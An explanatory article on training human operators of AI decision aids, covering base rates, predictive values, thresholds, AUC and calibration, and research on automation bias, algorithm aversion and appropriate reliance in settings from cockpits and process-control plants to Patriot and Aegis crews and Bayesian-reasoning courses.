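# Training operators of AI systems to recognise cognitive biases and to understand probabilities and performance metrics

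## Error rates, base rates and human biases: the basic ideas

An operator of an AI system is someone who uses its output to make or check decisions at work, such as a radiologist whose software marks suspect areas on a scan or a caseworker who sees a risk score beside a family's file. Training is meant to teach operators what a system's accuracy figures and scores mean, and to make them aware of the cognitive biases that lead people to rely on a machine too much or too little. It draws on elementary statistics and a few well-known findings in psychology.

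For example, a nurse in an eye-screening clinic has to decide whether to refer a patient to a specialist after software flags a photograph of the patient's retina as showing disease. The supplier's leaflet lists 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. The nurse wants to know how likely the patient is to be ill, but can't work this out from those two percentages alone.

### Four outcomes and the measures built from them

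A yes-or-no flag can turn out in four ways.

| | Disease present | Disease absent |
|---|---|---|
| Software flags the case | Hit | False alarm |
| Software leaves the case unflagged | Miss | Correct pass |

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the software flags, or hits divided by hits plus misses. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged, or correct passes divided by correct passes plus false alarms. Each figure describes one column of the table, so each starts from people whose condition is already known. The nurse sees the flag but not the disease, and so needs a figure for the top row, the positive predictive value. This is the share of flagged cases that are true cases, or hits divided by hits plus false alarms.

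Getting from the columns to the row takes one more number, the base rate, which is the share of all cases with the condition. If the clinic screens 10,000 people and 1% of them have the disease, the software flags 90 of the 100 who are ill. It also wrongly flags a tenth of the 9,900 who are healthy, which is 990 people. The nurse's patient is therefore one of 1,080 flagged people, of whom 90 are ill, so the chance of disease is 8.3%. If a specialist clinic where 10% of patients have the disease used the same software, with the same leaflet and the same error rates, a flagged patient's chance of disease would be 50%.

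| Of 10,000 cases | Base rate 1% | Base rate 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 90 | 900 |
| Misses | 10 | 100 |
| False alarms | 990 | 900 |
| Correct passes | 8,910 | 8,100 |
| Positive predictive value | 90 / 1,080 = 8.3% | 900 / 1,800 = 50% |

The number of false alarms hardly differs between the two clinics. What differs is how many true cases there are to find. In general:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate))

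For the screening clinic this gives 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.099), or 8.3% again. The calculation is quicker with odds. A flag multiplies the odds of disease by the likelihood ratio, which is sensitivity / (1 − specificity). Here that is 0.9 / 0.1 = 9 in both clinics, so the results differ only because the starting odds differ. In the screening clinic the odds start at 1 to 99 and rise to 9 to 99, which is one chance in twelve. In the specialist clinic they start at 1 to 9 and rise to 9 to 9, which is one chance in two.

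A flag that indicates an 8.3% chance is still worth attention, because that is more than eight times the chance before the software ran and about 74 times the chance for an unflagged patient (10 in 8,920). Overall accuracy, the share of all cases that the software classifies correctly, is a worse guide. It is 90% in both clinics, and a program that never flagged anybody would reach 99% in the screening clinic.

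### Moving the threshold

Most flags appear when the system's score for a case passes a threshold that somebody chose. The next table compares three hypothetical threshold settings for one system, using the same 10,000 people and 100 true cases from the screening clinic.

| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
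| High | 70% | 98% | 70 | 30 | 198 | 26.1% |
| Middle | 90% | 90% | 90 | 10 | 990 | 8.3% |
| Low | 98% | 70% | 98 | 2 | 2,970 | 3.2% |

Lowering the threshold from high to middle finds 20 more ill people and adds 792 false alarms, about 40 for each extra person found. Lowering it one more step finds 8 more and adds 1,980 false alarms, nearly 250 for each. The best setting depends on how much harm a missed disease does compared with a needless referral, which the software's test results don't measure.

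Suppliers and researchers often summarise a system's performance across all thresholds in a single number, the AUC (area under the curve). The curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate (1 − specificity) at every threshold. The area beneath it equals the probability that a randomly chosen true case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-case, so 0.5 means ranking no better than chance and 1 means perfect ranking. Joining the three settings above with straight lines gives an AUC of about 0.95. Despite this high AUC, 97 of every 100 flags at the low threshold would still be false.

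Operators seem to notice the gap. For *Understanding Clinicians' Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Mingels, Piehl and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight clinicians and eight AI experts. They reported that the AUC is hard to interpret and that clinicians need measures that relate more clearly to their decisions. The clinicians also wanted to know which patients had supplied the training data, so that they could judge whether their own patient belonged to that population. With only sixteen participants, recruited largely through the researchers' own networks, the study cannot show how common these views are, but the arithmetic alone justifies the complaint about the AUC.

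### Calibration

Some systems show the operator the score itself, either as a risk of disease or as a confidence score, which expresses how likely a single output is to be right. Operators may be inclined to take such a percentage at face value. This would be justified if the system were calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities matched observed frequencies, so that events given a 70% probability happened about 70% of the time.

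| People in group | Number ill | Observed frequency | Score from system A | Score from system B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 30 | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| 300 | 60 | 20% | 20% | 40% |
| 100 | 60 | 60% | 60% | 90% |

Systems A and B rank people in the same order, so they have the same AUC (0.78, counting ties as half). System A is well calibrated, but system B predicts illness in 27% of people on average when 15% are ill. If the clinic refers everyone with a score of 30% or more, system A sends 100 people to the specialist and system B sends 400.

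*Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes two British models of the ten-year risk of heart disease and stroke, which other researchers had tested on two million patients. QRISK2-2011 was well calibrated and had an AUC of 0.771. NICE Framingham had a slightly better AUC of 0.776 but overestimated risk. At the usual threshold of 20%, QRISK2-2011 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, and NICE Framingham would select 206. A buyer who compared only the AUCs would have chosen NICE Framingham, which would select nearly twice as many men for treatment.

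Good calibration does not guarantee a useful ranking either. A system that gave every one of the 1,000 people above a score of 15% would be calibrated, since 15% of them are ill, but its AUC would be 0.5. Operators need both properties, but studies of machine-learning models leave out calibration more often than any other performance measure, according to *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a review of risk scores in heart surgery.

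Van Calster and colleagues distinguish stricter and looser senses of calibration. The loosest compares the average predicted risk with the overall rate of events. In a stricter sense, which an operator would naturally assume, about 10 in 100 patients given a 10% risk have the disease. The suggested minimum for checking this at a particular hospital is 200 patients who have the condition and 200 who do not. One model for blocked heart arteries, built on 5,677 patients at 18 European and American centres, produced risks that were too high and too extreme when researchers tested it on 4,888 patients in Innsbruck, even though the disease was more common there (44% against 31%).

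### How people misjudge a system's advice

Perfectly reported figures would still pass through a human reader, and people depart from them in fairly regular ways.

Automation bias is relying on an automated output instead of checking for oneself. It takes two forms. An operator may follow wrong advice, as when the nurse records disease in a healthy-looking retina because the software flagged it. An operator may also miss something the system failed to flag, as when the nurse passes an unflagged photograph with a visible lesion in one corner. The second form is easier to overlook because there is no alert to review.

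The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a survey of the evidence with more than 100 contributors, concluded that automation bias persists with new AI tools. Both forms have been documented in aviation and monitoring work with older, non-AI automation. For AI, there is evidence from medical diagnosis and everyday chatbot use, including a study in which a writing assistant shifted its users' own opinions toward the ones it suggested. The size and persistence of the bias vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for their decisions. The report lists possible remedies, including helping users form accurate expectations of a system's performance and making them think slowly and deliberately. It also describes a clinical study in which doctors' ability to detect tumours without AI was about 6% lower after some months of working with it. That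 finding concerns skill rather than bias, but it matters for training because operators must be able to judge a case themselves in order to check the system's output.

Anchoring is the tendency to rely too heavily on an initial suggestion. For example, someone who would have guessed that a jar holds 400 beans might settle on 700 after seeing the software's estimate of 850. Researchers measure this influence as the "weight of advice", which is the change in the person's estimate divided by the difference between the advice and their original estimate. Here it is 300 / 450, or 0.67. A colleague's guess could have the same effect, since anchoring does not depend on trust in machines.

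Base-rate neglect is judging how likely something is from the evidence at hand while ignoring how common it is. The nurse who reads "90%" on the leaflet and takes the flagged patient to be 90% likely to be ill makes this mistake and overestimates the risk more than tenfold. Counts such as 90 out of 1,080, which psychologists call natural frequencies, make the error easier to see and have become a teaching method.

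Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a system's advice more than its record warrants, often after seeing it err. For example, after route-planning software once sends a van into a closed road, a dispatcher might plan by hand from then on, even though the software's routes are still faster. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) summarises earlier work showing that people turn against algorithms after seeing them make mistakes, even when the algorithms do better than humans overall.

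Low base rates probably contribute to this aversion. In the screening clinic, eleven in twelve flags are false even when the software performs as described in its leaflet. A nurse who follows up those flags could easily conclude that the software is broken, unless someone has explained the arithmetic.

### Measuring appropriate reliance

People err in both directions, so a measure of good use has to cover both. Appropriate reliance means accepting a system's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Trust questionnaires do not measure this, because a person can report high trust in a system just because it agrees with them. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured behaviour instead. In 20 of them, participants answered alone, saw the AI's advice and then gave a final answer.

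The person's first answer, the advice and the final answer can each be right or wrong, which makes eight combinations. When the first answer and the advice are both right, a right final answer reveals little about whether the person used the advice, since they might have ignored it. Researchers therefore now often count only the cases in which the first answer and the advice conflict.

| First answer | AI advice | Final answer | What happened |
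|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Accepted right advice |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Rejected wrong advice |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance |

The acceptance rate is the share of cases with correct advice in which the person switched to it, and the rejection rate is the share of cases with wrong advice in which the person kept their original answer. Older studies often reported only final accuracy or how often people changed their minds, and neither number shows whether people were rejecting correct advice or accepting wrong advice.

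*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of quiz teams with two AI advisers, shows why it is useful to count under-reliance and over-reliance separately. The teams missed 3.9% of their chances to gain from right advice (under-reliance), and wrong advice misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they had started out right (over-reliance). They were, if anything, slightly too cautious about accepting advice. But when one of the AIs agreed with a team's wrong answer, under-reliance rose to 64.5%, a weakness that an overall average would not have shown.

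Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, used the two rates to compare ways of presenting a chatbot's advice to 400 online participants. Half of the task was difficult logic questions from the American law-school admission test. With plain advice, people accepted 66% of the right suggestions and rejected 44% of the wrong ones. Adding a one-line reminder to verify the information raised these rates to 71% and 56%, though the first gain could easily be due to chance. Across all versions of the advice, participants answered 46.1% of these questions correctly, whereas always choosing the better of their own answer and the chatbot's would have given 62.1%.

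In the other half of the task, participants estimated the number of beans in a jar. One version of the advice gave the reasoning but not the final figure, so participants had to do the last calculation themselves. If any movement toward the advice is counted as acceptance, rejection of bad advice rose from 15% to 43%, but acceptance of good advice fell from 91% to 67%. Evaluators who measured only over-reliance would have judged this a clear success.

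### Why scepticism alone is not enough

A course that only warns people about AI errors may well produce the same pattern. Suppose an operator reviews 1,000 outputs from a system that is right 90% of the time. Before the course, the operator accepts 95% of the right outputs and rejects 40% of the wrong ones, handling 855 + 40 = 895 correctly. After the course, the operator trusts the system less, accepts 80% of the right outputs and rejects 60% of the wrong ones, handling 720 + 60 = 780 correctly. The operator now catches 20 more wrong outputs but also rejects 135 more right ones. This is an improvement only if accepting a wrong output does at least 6.75 times as much harm as rejecting a right one.

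This operator has changed much as a system does when an engineer moves its threshold. The operator now demands more before accepting anything, good or bad, and may be no better than before at telling the two apart. If that ability improved, one rate would rise without the other falling.

In an experiment by Beck and colleagues, 2,784 participants checked figures for greenhouse-gas emissions that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables in company reports. The researchers had planted the errors by hand. People who had expressed a less favourable view of AI in a survey a week earlier accepted fewer wrong figures, rejected more right ones, and were more accurate overall. Scepticism helped because four of the seven figures that counted toward the score were wrong, so the result is not a general case for scepticism. With the same mix of right and wrong figures, the two imaginary operators from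 the previous example would swap places, with the sceptical one handling 69% correctly and the trusting one 64%. The survey also measured an attitude that people already held, so it cannot show what would happen if somebody were trained to adopt it.

A second result from the same experiment needs a similar qualification. Participants made fewer corrections when they had to type in the right value themselves, which Bengio and colleagues cite as evidence of automation bias. They let more wrong figures through but also rejected fewer right ones, and their accuracy was no worse (68% against 66% in the raw data, with no reliable difference after adjustment for participants' characteristics). Knowledge of the subject mattered far more. Participants caught 82% of the figures with mangled digits but only 31% of the errors that required an understanding of the reporting rules, and a general warning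 about AI seems unlikely to have helped them with the latter.

There is some direct evidence that training can make people rely on an AI too little. In *To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024), 234 people used an AI's help to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine. Some first practised on eight reviews, marking where the AI's explanation went wrong and learning each time whether its advice had been correct. The researchers had hoped for more appropriate reliance but found less reliance. They suspect that seeing the system's weaknesses early put people off. The AI was wrong in half of the practice cases, which may also have given participants too low an opinion of it. Early errors do not always have this effect. Beck and colleagues showed some participants three wrong suggestions at the start and others three right ones, and found no meaningful difference in what the two groups did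 afterwards.

Research on spotting fake images suggests that the amount and focus of training matter. According to *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (2025), an earlier study found that repeatedly drilling people in the telltale flaws of synthetic images made them more likely to call any image synthetic. A single short lesson on a few highly diagnostic flaws improved detection without that side effect.

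Reducing one type of error does not always increase the other. In *Think Before You Accept*, Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026) gave university students eight AI suggestions for revising a piece of their own writing, four of them deliberately flawed. Students who had to write down a reason for each decision adopted 41% of the flawed suggestions, compared with 65% for students who only made the choice. They also adopted 86% of the sound suggestions, compared with 81%. The study changed the procedure rather than training the students, and it is unclear why the change worked, because many of the written reasons were superficial. Still, students adopted far fewer flawed suggestions without adopting fewer sound ones, which is the result a training programme should aim for.

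Such results are in the minority across the field. Raees and Papangelis classed the effect on appropriate reliance as positive in seven of the studies they reviewed, negative in five and absent in six. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) adds that lessons in AI literacy (general instruction in how AI systems work and fail) had succeeded only for people with certain characteristics. Twenty of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review tested novices, often on tasks unrelated to their work, so the results may not apply to pilots or physicians.

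### When the data or the model changes

An operator who has learned a system's error rates has learned them for one model and one stream of cases, and either can change.

Dataset shift is a mismatch between the data a model was built on and the data it is now used on. Van Calster and colleagues give the example of fertility clinics, where new ways of freezing and transferring embryos can worsen the calibration of models that predict treatment success.

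A model update replaces a model in use with a retrained or otherwise changed version. The change may be small, such as shifting every risk estimate up or down to match the local base rate, or it may involve refitting the whole model. Even an update that raises overall accuracy can introduce errors in cases the old model got right, and a compatibility score measures these new errors.

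## Pilots, plant operators and missile crews: warnings compared with practice on failures

The idea of automation bias comes from research on aircraft cockpits in the 1990s, when computers had taken over navigation, fuel calculations and much of the work of detecting faults. Kathleen Mosier, a psychologist at NASA's Ames Research Center, and Linda Skitka, of the University of Illinois at Chicago, suspected that aids meant to reduce human error were also creating new kinds of error. They and their colleagues had pilots who were used to computerised cockpits fly simulated flights with built-in opportunities for the two forms of the bias, which they called commission errors (following a wrong directive from the automation) and omission errors (missing an event that the automation also missed).

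### The first cockpit simulations

People also miss things when they have no automation, so the researchers needed a comparison. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes one with 80 undergraduates and a simple flight simulation on a personal computer. The students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target. They also had to press a button whenever they passed a marked point on a map or a gauge entered its red zone. Half the students had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The experimenters told these students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and the map were always right.

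The eight flights included 100 events, and the aid failed to announce six of them. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these six (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 (3%). The aid also gave six wrong directives, each of which students could have caught by glancing at the gauges or map. Students with the aid followed 3.92 of these directives on average, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

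Students who used the aid still did better than those who worked without it, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events compared with 84. A course that persuaded them to ignore it would therefore have made them worse at the task.

The students relied on the aid too much even though they believed it could fail. When Skitka asked them afterwards, they guessed that it had announced about 81% of events, though it had announced 94%, and they underestimated the accuracy of its directives by a similar margin. Those who felt that the aid let them hand over responsibility for the map and gauges made more errors of both kinds. A bare warning that the aid can fail would probably have added little, since the students already believed this.

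### Telling crews about the bias

Skitka's second experiment tested several instructions on 144 students, 48 flying alone and 96 in pairs. All were told that the aid was good but imperfect. One group was also told that they could check its directives against the gauges and map, and a second group that they had to check them. A third group was also required to check, and was told that people tend to rely too much on such aids, what two errors result and how to avoid them. The aid again missed six events and gave six wrong directives.

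| Instruction | Wrong directives followed (of 6) |
|---|---|
| You can check the directives | 3.84 |
| You must check the directives | 3.31 |
| You must check them, and here are the errors people make | 2.59 |

The explanation made a difference, but the order to check had no reliable effect on its own. Showing half the crews the word "Verify" beside every directive had no effect either. Adding a second crew member also made no difference, although the co-pilots had to solve arithmetic problems while watching the instruments. Skitka mentions a parallel simulator study with real pilots, in which the bias also persisted in two-person crews.

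None of the instructions affected omission errors. Crews missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events. In a journal article on solo and two-person crews, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick also reported that training about the bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. A likely reason is that a directive on the screen reminds people of the lesson, whereas nothing appears when the aid misses an event, so the operator has to remember to look without a cue. The experiment did not test this explanation, but it would also explain why the "Verify" prompt did not reduce omissions, since the prompt appeared only when the aid announced something.

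A few minutes of instruction cut commission errors by about a third, which is a worthwhile gain, but the best-instructed crews still followed 43% of the wrong directives. They also flew directly after the briefing, so the study doesn't show whether the lesson would last a month. Skitka doesn't report how many correct directives crews ignored, so some of the gain may reflect a general reluctance to follow the aid.

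Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concluded that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". It found the bias in experts as well as novices, and in teams as well as individuals. Skitka's result is compatible with this if "prevented" means eliminated, but the conclusion is too pessimistic as advice to a course designer, because a brief explanation did reduce one of the two errors. Complacency is the tendency to stop monitoring an automated task when other tasks compete for attention. The review also concluded that simple practice does not cure it, but most practice consists of using an aid that works.

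### Letting trainees experience failures

A group at the Berlin Institute of Technology tested practice with a diagnostic aid that sometimes failed. Trainees supervised a simulated process-control plant, a spacecraft life-support system that regulates oxygen, nitrogen, carbon dioxide, temperature and pressure. Occasionally a valve leaked or a sensor broke, and the aid raised an alarm, named the fault and listed the repair steps. Trainees could check the aid by clicking on tank levels, flow rates or a graph of recent readings. Each reading disappeared after ten seconds and took another click to bring back, so the researchers could count every check.

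In the group's first experiment, published in 2006, all the trainees heard that the aid might fail, and some of them also met false diagnoses during training. According to Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey's *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), those who had met false diagnoses later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly than those who had only heard about the possibility. But they were no more suspicious that the aid might miss a fault, and did not look at the plant any more often while the aid was reporting no fault.

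The 2008 experiment reversed the arrangement by using missed alarms as the training failures. Twenty-four engineering students took part, but the researchers later excluded one for not following the procedure. The students first spent a four-hour session learning to find and manage faults by hand. On another day they learned to use the aid and were explicitly warned that it could fail and that they should cross-check it. The aid then caught all ten practice faults for one group and missed two of the ten for the other. To ensure that trainees noticed the misses, the experimenter had them write down every fault and reviewed their detection record with them after each 20-minute block.

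The test lasted 100 minutes. The aid handled the first nine faults correctly, which gave everyone time to get comfortable with it, and then missed the tenth. It handled the next two correctly, missed the thirteenth and misdiagnosed the fourteenth.

| | Only warned | Also met missed alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Checks per minute shortly before a fault | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Failed to notice the first unannounced fault | 80% | 18% |
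| Failed to notice the second unannounced fault | 22% | 18% |
| Relevant readings checked after a diagnosis | about 60% | about 60% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | about 74% | about 74% |

The groups differed greatly on the first unannounced fault. They were tiny (the percentages correspond to roughly 8 of 10 people and 2 of 11), so the exact size of the difference means little, but it would rarely arise by chance. The difference had disappeared by the second such fault, apparently because the warned group had learned from one real failure what the other group had learned in training. Practice therefore protected people against the first failure, which could be the one that matters in a real plant, particularly if the aid is so reliable that an operator meets only one or two failures in a career.

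The warning may have done so little because people have to recall a warning at the right moment, whereas living through a failure changes how often they look. The click counts fit this explanation well. Both groups had heard the same warning, but the group that had also experienced missed alarms checked about a third more often during the first nine faults, before anything had gone wrong in the test. In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey varied how long people worked with a similar aid before it failed and whether this was their first or second failure. They too found that failures had a particularly strong effect. These results don't prove the explanation, because the researchers measured what people did, not what they remembered. The experimenter's feedback may also account for much of the effect, since a missed alarm can hardly change trainees' opinion of the aid if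 they never notice it.

### What practice left untouched

Practice on missed alarms did not reduce commission errors. Seventeen of the 23 trainees started the wrong repair on the aid's advice, in almost equal proportions in the two groups. Over the first nine faults, the trainees who later caught the wrong diagnosis had checked 89% of the readings needed to confirm each diagnosis, compared with 49% for those who followed it.

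About a fifth of those who followed the wrong diagnosis had called up every reading that contradicted it, so more checking would not have helped them. A later paper, *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012), distinguishes three causes of commission errors: checking too little, looking at the contradictory evidence without taking it in, and seeing it but giving it too little weight. Practice that makes people check more often addresses the first. The other two seem to call for training in how to interpret the evidence, which means training in the job itself.

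Put side by side, the two Berlin experiments show how narrow the effect of practice was.

| Failure met in training | Checking of diagnoses | Checking while no alarm showed |
|---|---|---|
| False diagnoses | Increased | No change |
| Missed alarms | No change | Increased |

The trainees seem to have judged the aid's alarm and its diagnoses separately. Bahner and colleagues recommend that training include failures of every function an aid performs. They also consider the narrow effect of the training partly desirable, because an operator who has seen the alarm fail should not lose trust in diagnoses that have always been right. Practice in He and colleagues' hotel-review experiment lowered reliance in general, but the AI was wrong in half of the practice cases. By contrast, the Berlin aid missed two faults in ten and diagnosed the rest correctly. The proportion of failures in training may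 therefore matter as much as their presence, though the two tasks differ in too many other ways to be sure from this comparison.

The "every function" standard is hard to meet for a modern AI system. The Berlin aid could fail in two ways, both scripted by its designers. A model that reads scans might miss small lesions, mistake scars for disease and do badly on images from one type of scanner, and there may be no complete list of its failures. If practice on one failure carries over as poorly as it did in Berlin, a course built on past errors would leave operators unprepared for new kinds of error.

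Another reason not to treat these percentages as estimates of how people behave with current AI is that operators in both laboratories needed only a glance or a few clicks to consult instruments that were always right. These older experiments are the source of the idea that hearing about failures and experiencing them have different effects, and that omission and commission errors need separate training. Experiments with physicians are a harder test of that idea, because a doctor who doubts an AI's reading of a scan has no infallible instrument to check.

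### Patriot and Aegis

Outside the laboratory, operators also work under standing orders, which can support their training or undo it. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compares how the US Army runs Patriot, its ground-based air-defence missile system, with how the US Navy runs Aegis, its shipboard combat system. Both systems can track and identify aircraft and missiles and guide weapons against them with a great deal of automation. According to the report, the Army's approach leaned towards trusting the system, while the Navy's leaned towards trusting the human.

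Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita attribute the difference to the organisations. Similar technology can lead to very different behaviour depending on doctrine (the standing rules for how crews use a system), training and certification (the tests a crew must pass before operating it), and a bias can enter through any of them. For example, a crew that has practised on false identifications and learned to question them will have little opportunity to do so if doctrine lets the system fire unless somebody intervenes within a few seconds. If the certification test rewards speed, crews will learn to be fast even if their training taught them to check. The report recommends that organisations review these policies regularly and update them as the technology changes.

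Both arrangements have gone wrong. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen, after the system misidentified the aircraft as missiles. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, an Aegis cruiser, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed 290 people. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) write in *What is Human in Judgment?* that Aegis had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own mistaken judgement instead. Training the crew only to distrust its equipment would not have prevented this error.

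The comparison of Patriot and Aegis is observational, since nobody randomly assigned crews to Army or Navy rules. The two services face different threats, work in different surroundings, and select and promote their people differently. There were also far too few disasters to estimate an error rate. The cases make it plausible that training depends on doctrine and certification, but they can't show how much of the difference between the services was due to training.

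### Cadets and civilians

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin then compared future officers with civilians on the same task. In May 2025 they surveyed 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, who study military decision-making and receive some instruction in working with AI. The civilians were 702 people aged 25 or under who had attended university and had taken part in a nine-country survey in 2022.

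Participants had to identify aircraft as friendly or enemy from the taper of the wing and the shapes of the wing tip and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they classified ten more aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each and parts of the picture obscured. In most rounds they then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser either as extensively tested and trained for these conditions or as still undergoing testing. The researchers also randomised whether the advice was right.

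The main results come from the five easier rounds, in which participants could always verify the answer for themselves.

| Rounds with AI advice | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice | 3.9% (20 of 516) | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) |
| Did not switch when the AI was right | 44.4% (229 of 516) | 45.1% (718 of 1,592) |

The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often. These percentages include rounds in which the advice was right, so nobody could be misled. When the researchers looked only at rounds with wrong advice, and adjusted for age, sex, practice scores, knowledge of AI and attitudes to it, they estimated that cadets followed the advice 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%.

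The groups hardly differ on the second row. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin conclude that whatever made the cadets resistant to bad advice did not make them readier to take good advice. This would fit the Berlin finding that training can reduce one error without reducing another, but the figures may not measure reluctance to take advice. The totals of 516 and 1,592 are close to the number of easy rounds in which each group would have received any AI advice (about 524 and 1,560, given that four of the nine experimental conditions involved an AI). So the second row seems to include people who had already named the aircraft correctly and had no reason to switch when the AI gave the same answer. The cadets also got 77% correct in the practice rounds, compared with 52% for the other group, so they would have had fewer mistakes for the AI to correct. The figures could therefore hide a real difference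 in willingness to accept good advice.

It is also uncertain whether training explains the first row. Cadets choose a military career and West Point selects them, so they may have differed from the comparison group before any training. The two surveys were also three years apart, and exposure to AI grew in that time. The cadets scored higher on AI knowledge, familiarity and experience, but in the adjusted analysis this background did not predict who would follow wrong advice. If their education did help, general practice in making consequential decisions may have contributed more than lessons about AI. The study could not test omission errors because participants could correct an answer only after receiving advice.

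The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when they believed the adviser had undergone extensive testing, but whether the adviser was an AI or a human made little difference. The young civilians did not respond to either description. It is good for operators to pay attention to a system's test record, but doing so could not improve anyone's answers in this experiment because the extensively tested advisers were wrong just as often as the others.

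## Short courses in base rates and probability judgement

The cadets at West Point took an adviser's test record into account, but an operator who does the same still has to work out what the record implies for a particular case. Psychologists have taught this kind of reasoning in sessions of half an hour to two hours, mostly to students and volunteers and without any AI. Some courses teach a single calculation, from a test's error rates to the chance that a positive result is right. Others teach habits for estimating how likely an event is when no formula applies, or try to reduce several biases in one session.

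### Percentages or counts

Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer (2001), in *Teaching Bayesian Reasoning in Less Than Two Hours*, compared teaching the calculation as a formula with teaching it as a count of imaginary people. The formula is Bayes' rule, of which the equation for the positive predictive value is a special case. Suppose that 2% of the people who come for screening have a disease, and that the test flags 80% of those who have it and 5% of those who don't. By the formula, the chance that a flagged person has the disease is

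(0.80 × 0.02) / (0.80 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.98) = 0.016 / 0.065 = 24.6%

Counting people gives the same probability. In a hypothetical group of 1,000, 20 people have the disease, and the test flags 16 of them. It also flags 49 of the 980 healthy people. Of the 65 people flagged, 16 are ill, which is 24.6%.

To use the formula, the learner must weight each rate by the size of the group it applies to. People who forget this step calculate 0.80 / (0.80 + 0.05) and get 94%. With natural frequencies, the learner only has to add and divide, because the counts of 16 and 49 already reflect how far the healthy outnumber the ill. Saying that the test flags "80 out of 100 ill people and 5 out of 100 healthy people" doesn't help, because these counts make the two groups look equally large and can lead to the same wrong answer.

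Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer built both methods into a computer tutorial. Students in the formula version picked the relevant percentages out of a short story and put them into Bayes' rule. Students in the counting version either marked squares on a grid, each standing for one person, or filled in a tree that split a group of people into ill and healthy and then into flagged and unflagged. The program demonstrated the steps on sample problems and then helped the students through more. Students improved with both versions, and both carried over to new problems about equally well. But the students who had learned to count improved more straight away and kept more of that gain when retested weeks later.

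A classroom experiment partly repeats this result. Ruscio's *Comparing Bayes's Theorem to Frequency-Based Approaches to Teaching Bayesian Reasoning* describes teaching 113 students to solve a mammogram problem with the formula, a two-by-two table, a grid or a tree. The students had written instructions, a group demonstration and a chance to ask questions. All four groups then did equally well on new problems, but four weeks later the formula group solved fewer than the others. Testing the students only at the end of the lesson would have missed this difference. One plausible reason for it is that people can't rebuild a formula they have half forgotten, but can work out the rest of the other methods if they remember to start with 1,000 people.

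### Physicians and mammograms

Doctors need training in base rates as much as students do. Gigerenzer, writing in the magazine of the Association for Psychological Science, describes experiments in which physicians estimated the chance that a woman with a positive screening mammogram has breast cancer. Their answers ranged from 1% to 90%. In 2007 he gave a similar problem to about 160 gynaecologists on a training course, along with the base rate, the error rates and four possible answers. The correct answer was about one in ten, and only 21% chose it, slightly fewer than the 25% expected from guessing. After about an hour of training in how to turn the percentages into counts, 87% chose correctly.

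This is a large change among the people who explain such results to patients. However, the study compared one group with itself on the same day and had no untrained group. Doctors who had just heard a lecture on why the answer is surprisingly low also had a good hint about which option to choose. The result shows that an hour is enough for physicians to follow the reasoning, but not whether they would still use it in a clinic three months later.

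Teaching on simple problems can carry over to harder ones. In one experiment, people who had learned to use natural frequencies for a single yes-or-no test then solved 40% of problems in which the test had three possible results, and 81% of problems that combined two tests. Operators of AI systems can face both kinds of problem. Some systems sort patients into low, medium and high risk, and an operator may have a laboratory result to combine with the software's flag.

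Counts also help operators interpret relative figures, which suppliers like to use. *Helping Doctors and Patients Make Sense of Health Statistics* gives the example of a claim that mammography screening cuts breast cancer deaths by 25%, which means one fewer death among 1,000 women. Likewise, if a supplier says its new version "misses 25% fewer cancers", the new version may miss three cancers per 1,000 people screened, where the old one missed four.

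### How much the format does by itself

If counts are easier to understand, perhaps suppliers could print them and nobody would need a course. Psychologists have often tested the effect of format alone by giving people the same problem in probabilities or in natural frequencies, without any teaching. *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective?* (McDowell and Jacobs, 2016) is a meta-analysis, which statistically pools the results of many studies, and covers twenty years of this research. On average, 4% of people solved the problem when it was given in probabilities and 24% when it was given in natural frequencies.

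Stating a probability problem in counts instead of percentages increases the share of correct answers sixfold, but three-quarters of people still get it wrong. Part of the reason seems to be that many people convert the counts back into percentages, perhaps because they think that is the proper way to do mathematics, and then get confused. Numeracy also matters. Chapman and Liu (2009), in *Numeracy, frequency, and Bayesian reasoning*, gave such problems to 342 college students and found that counts helped mainly those already good with numbers.

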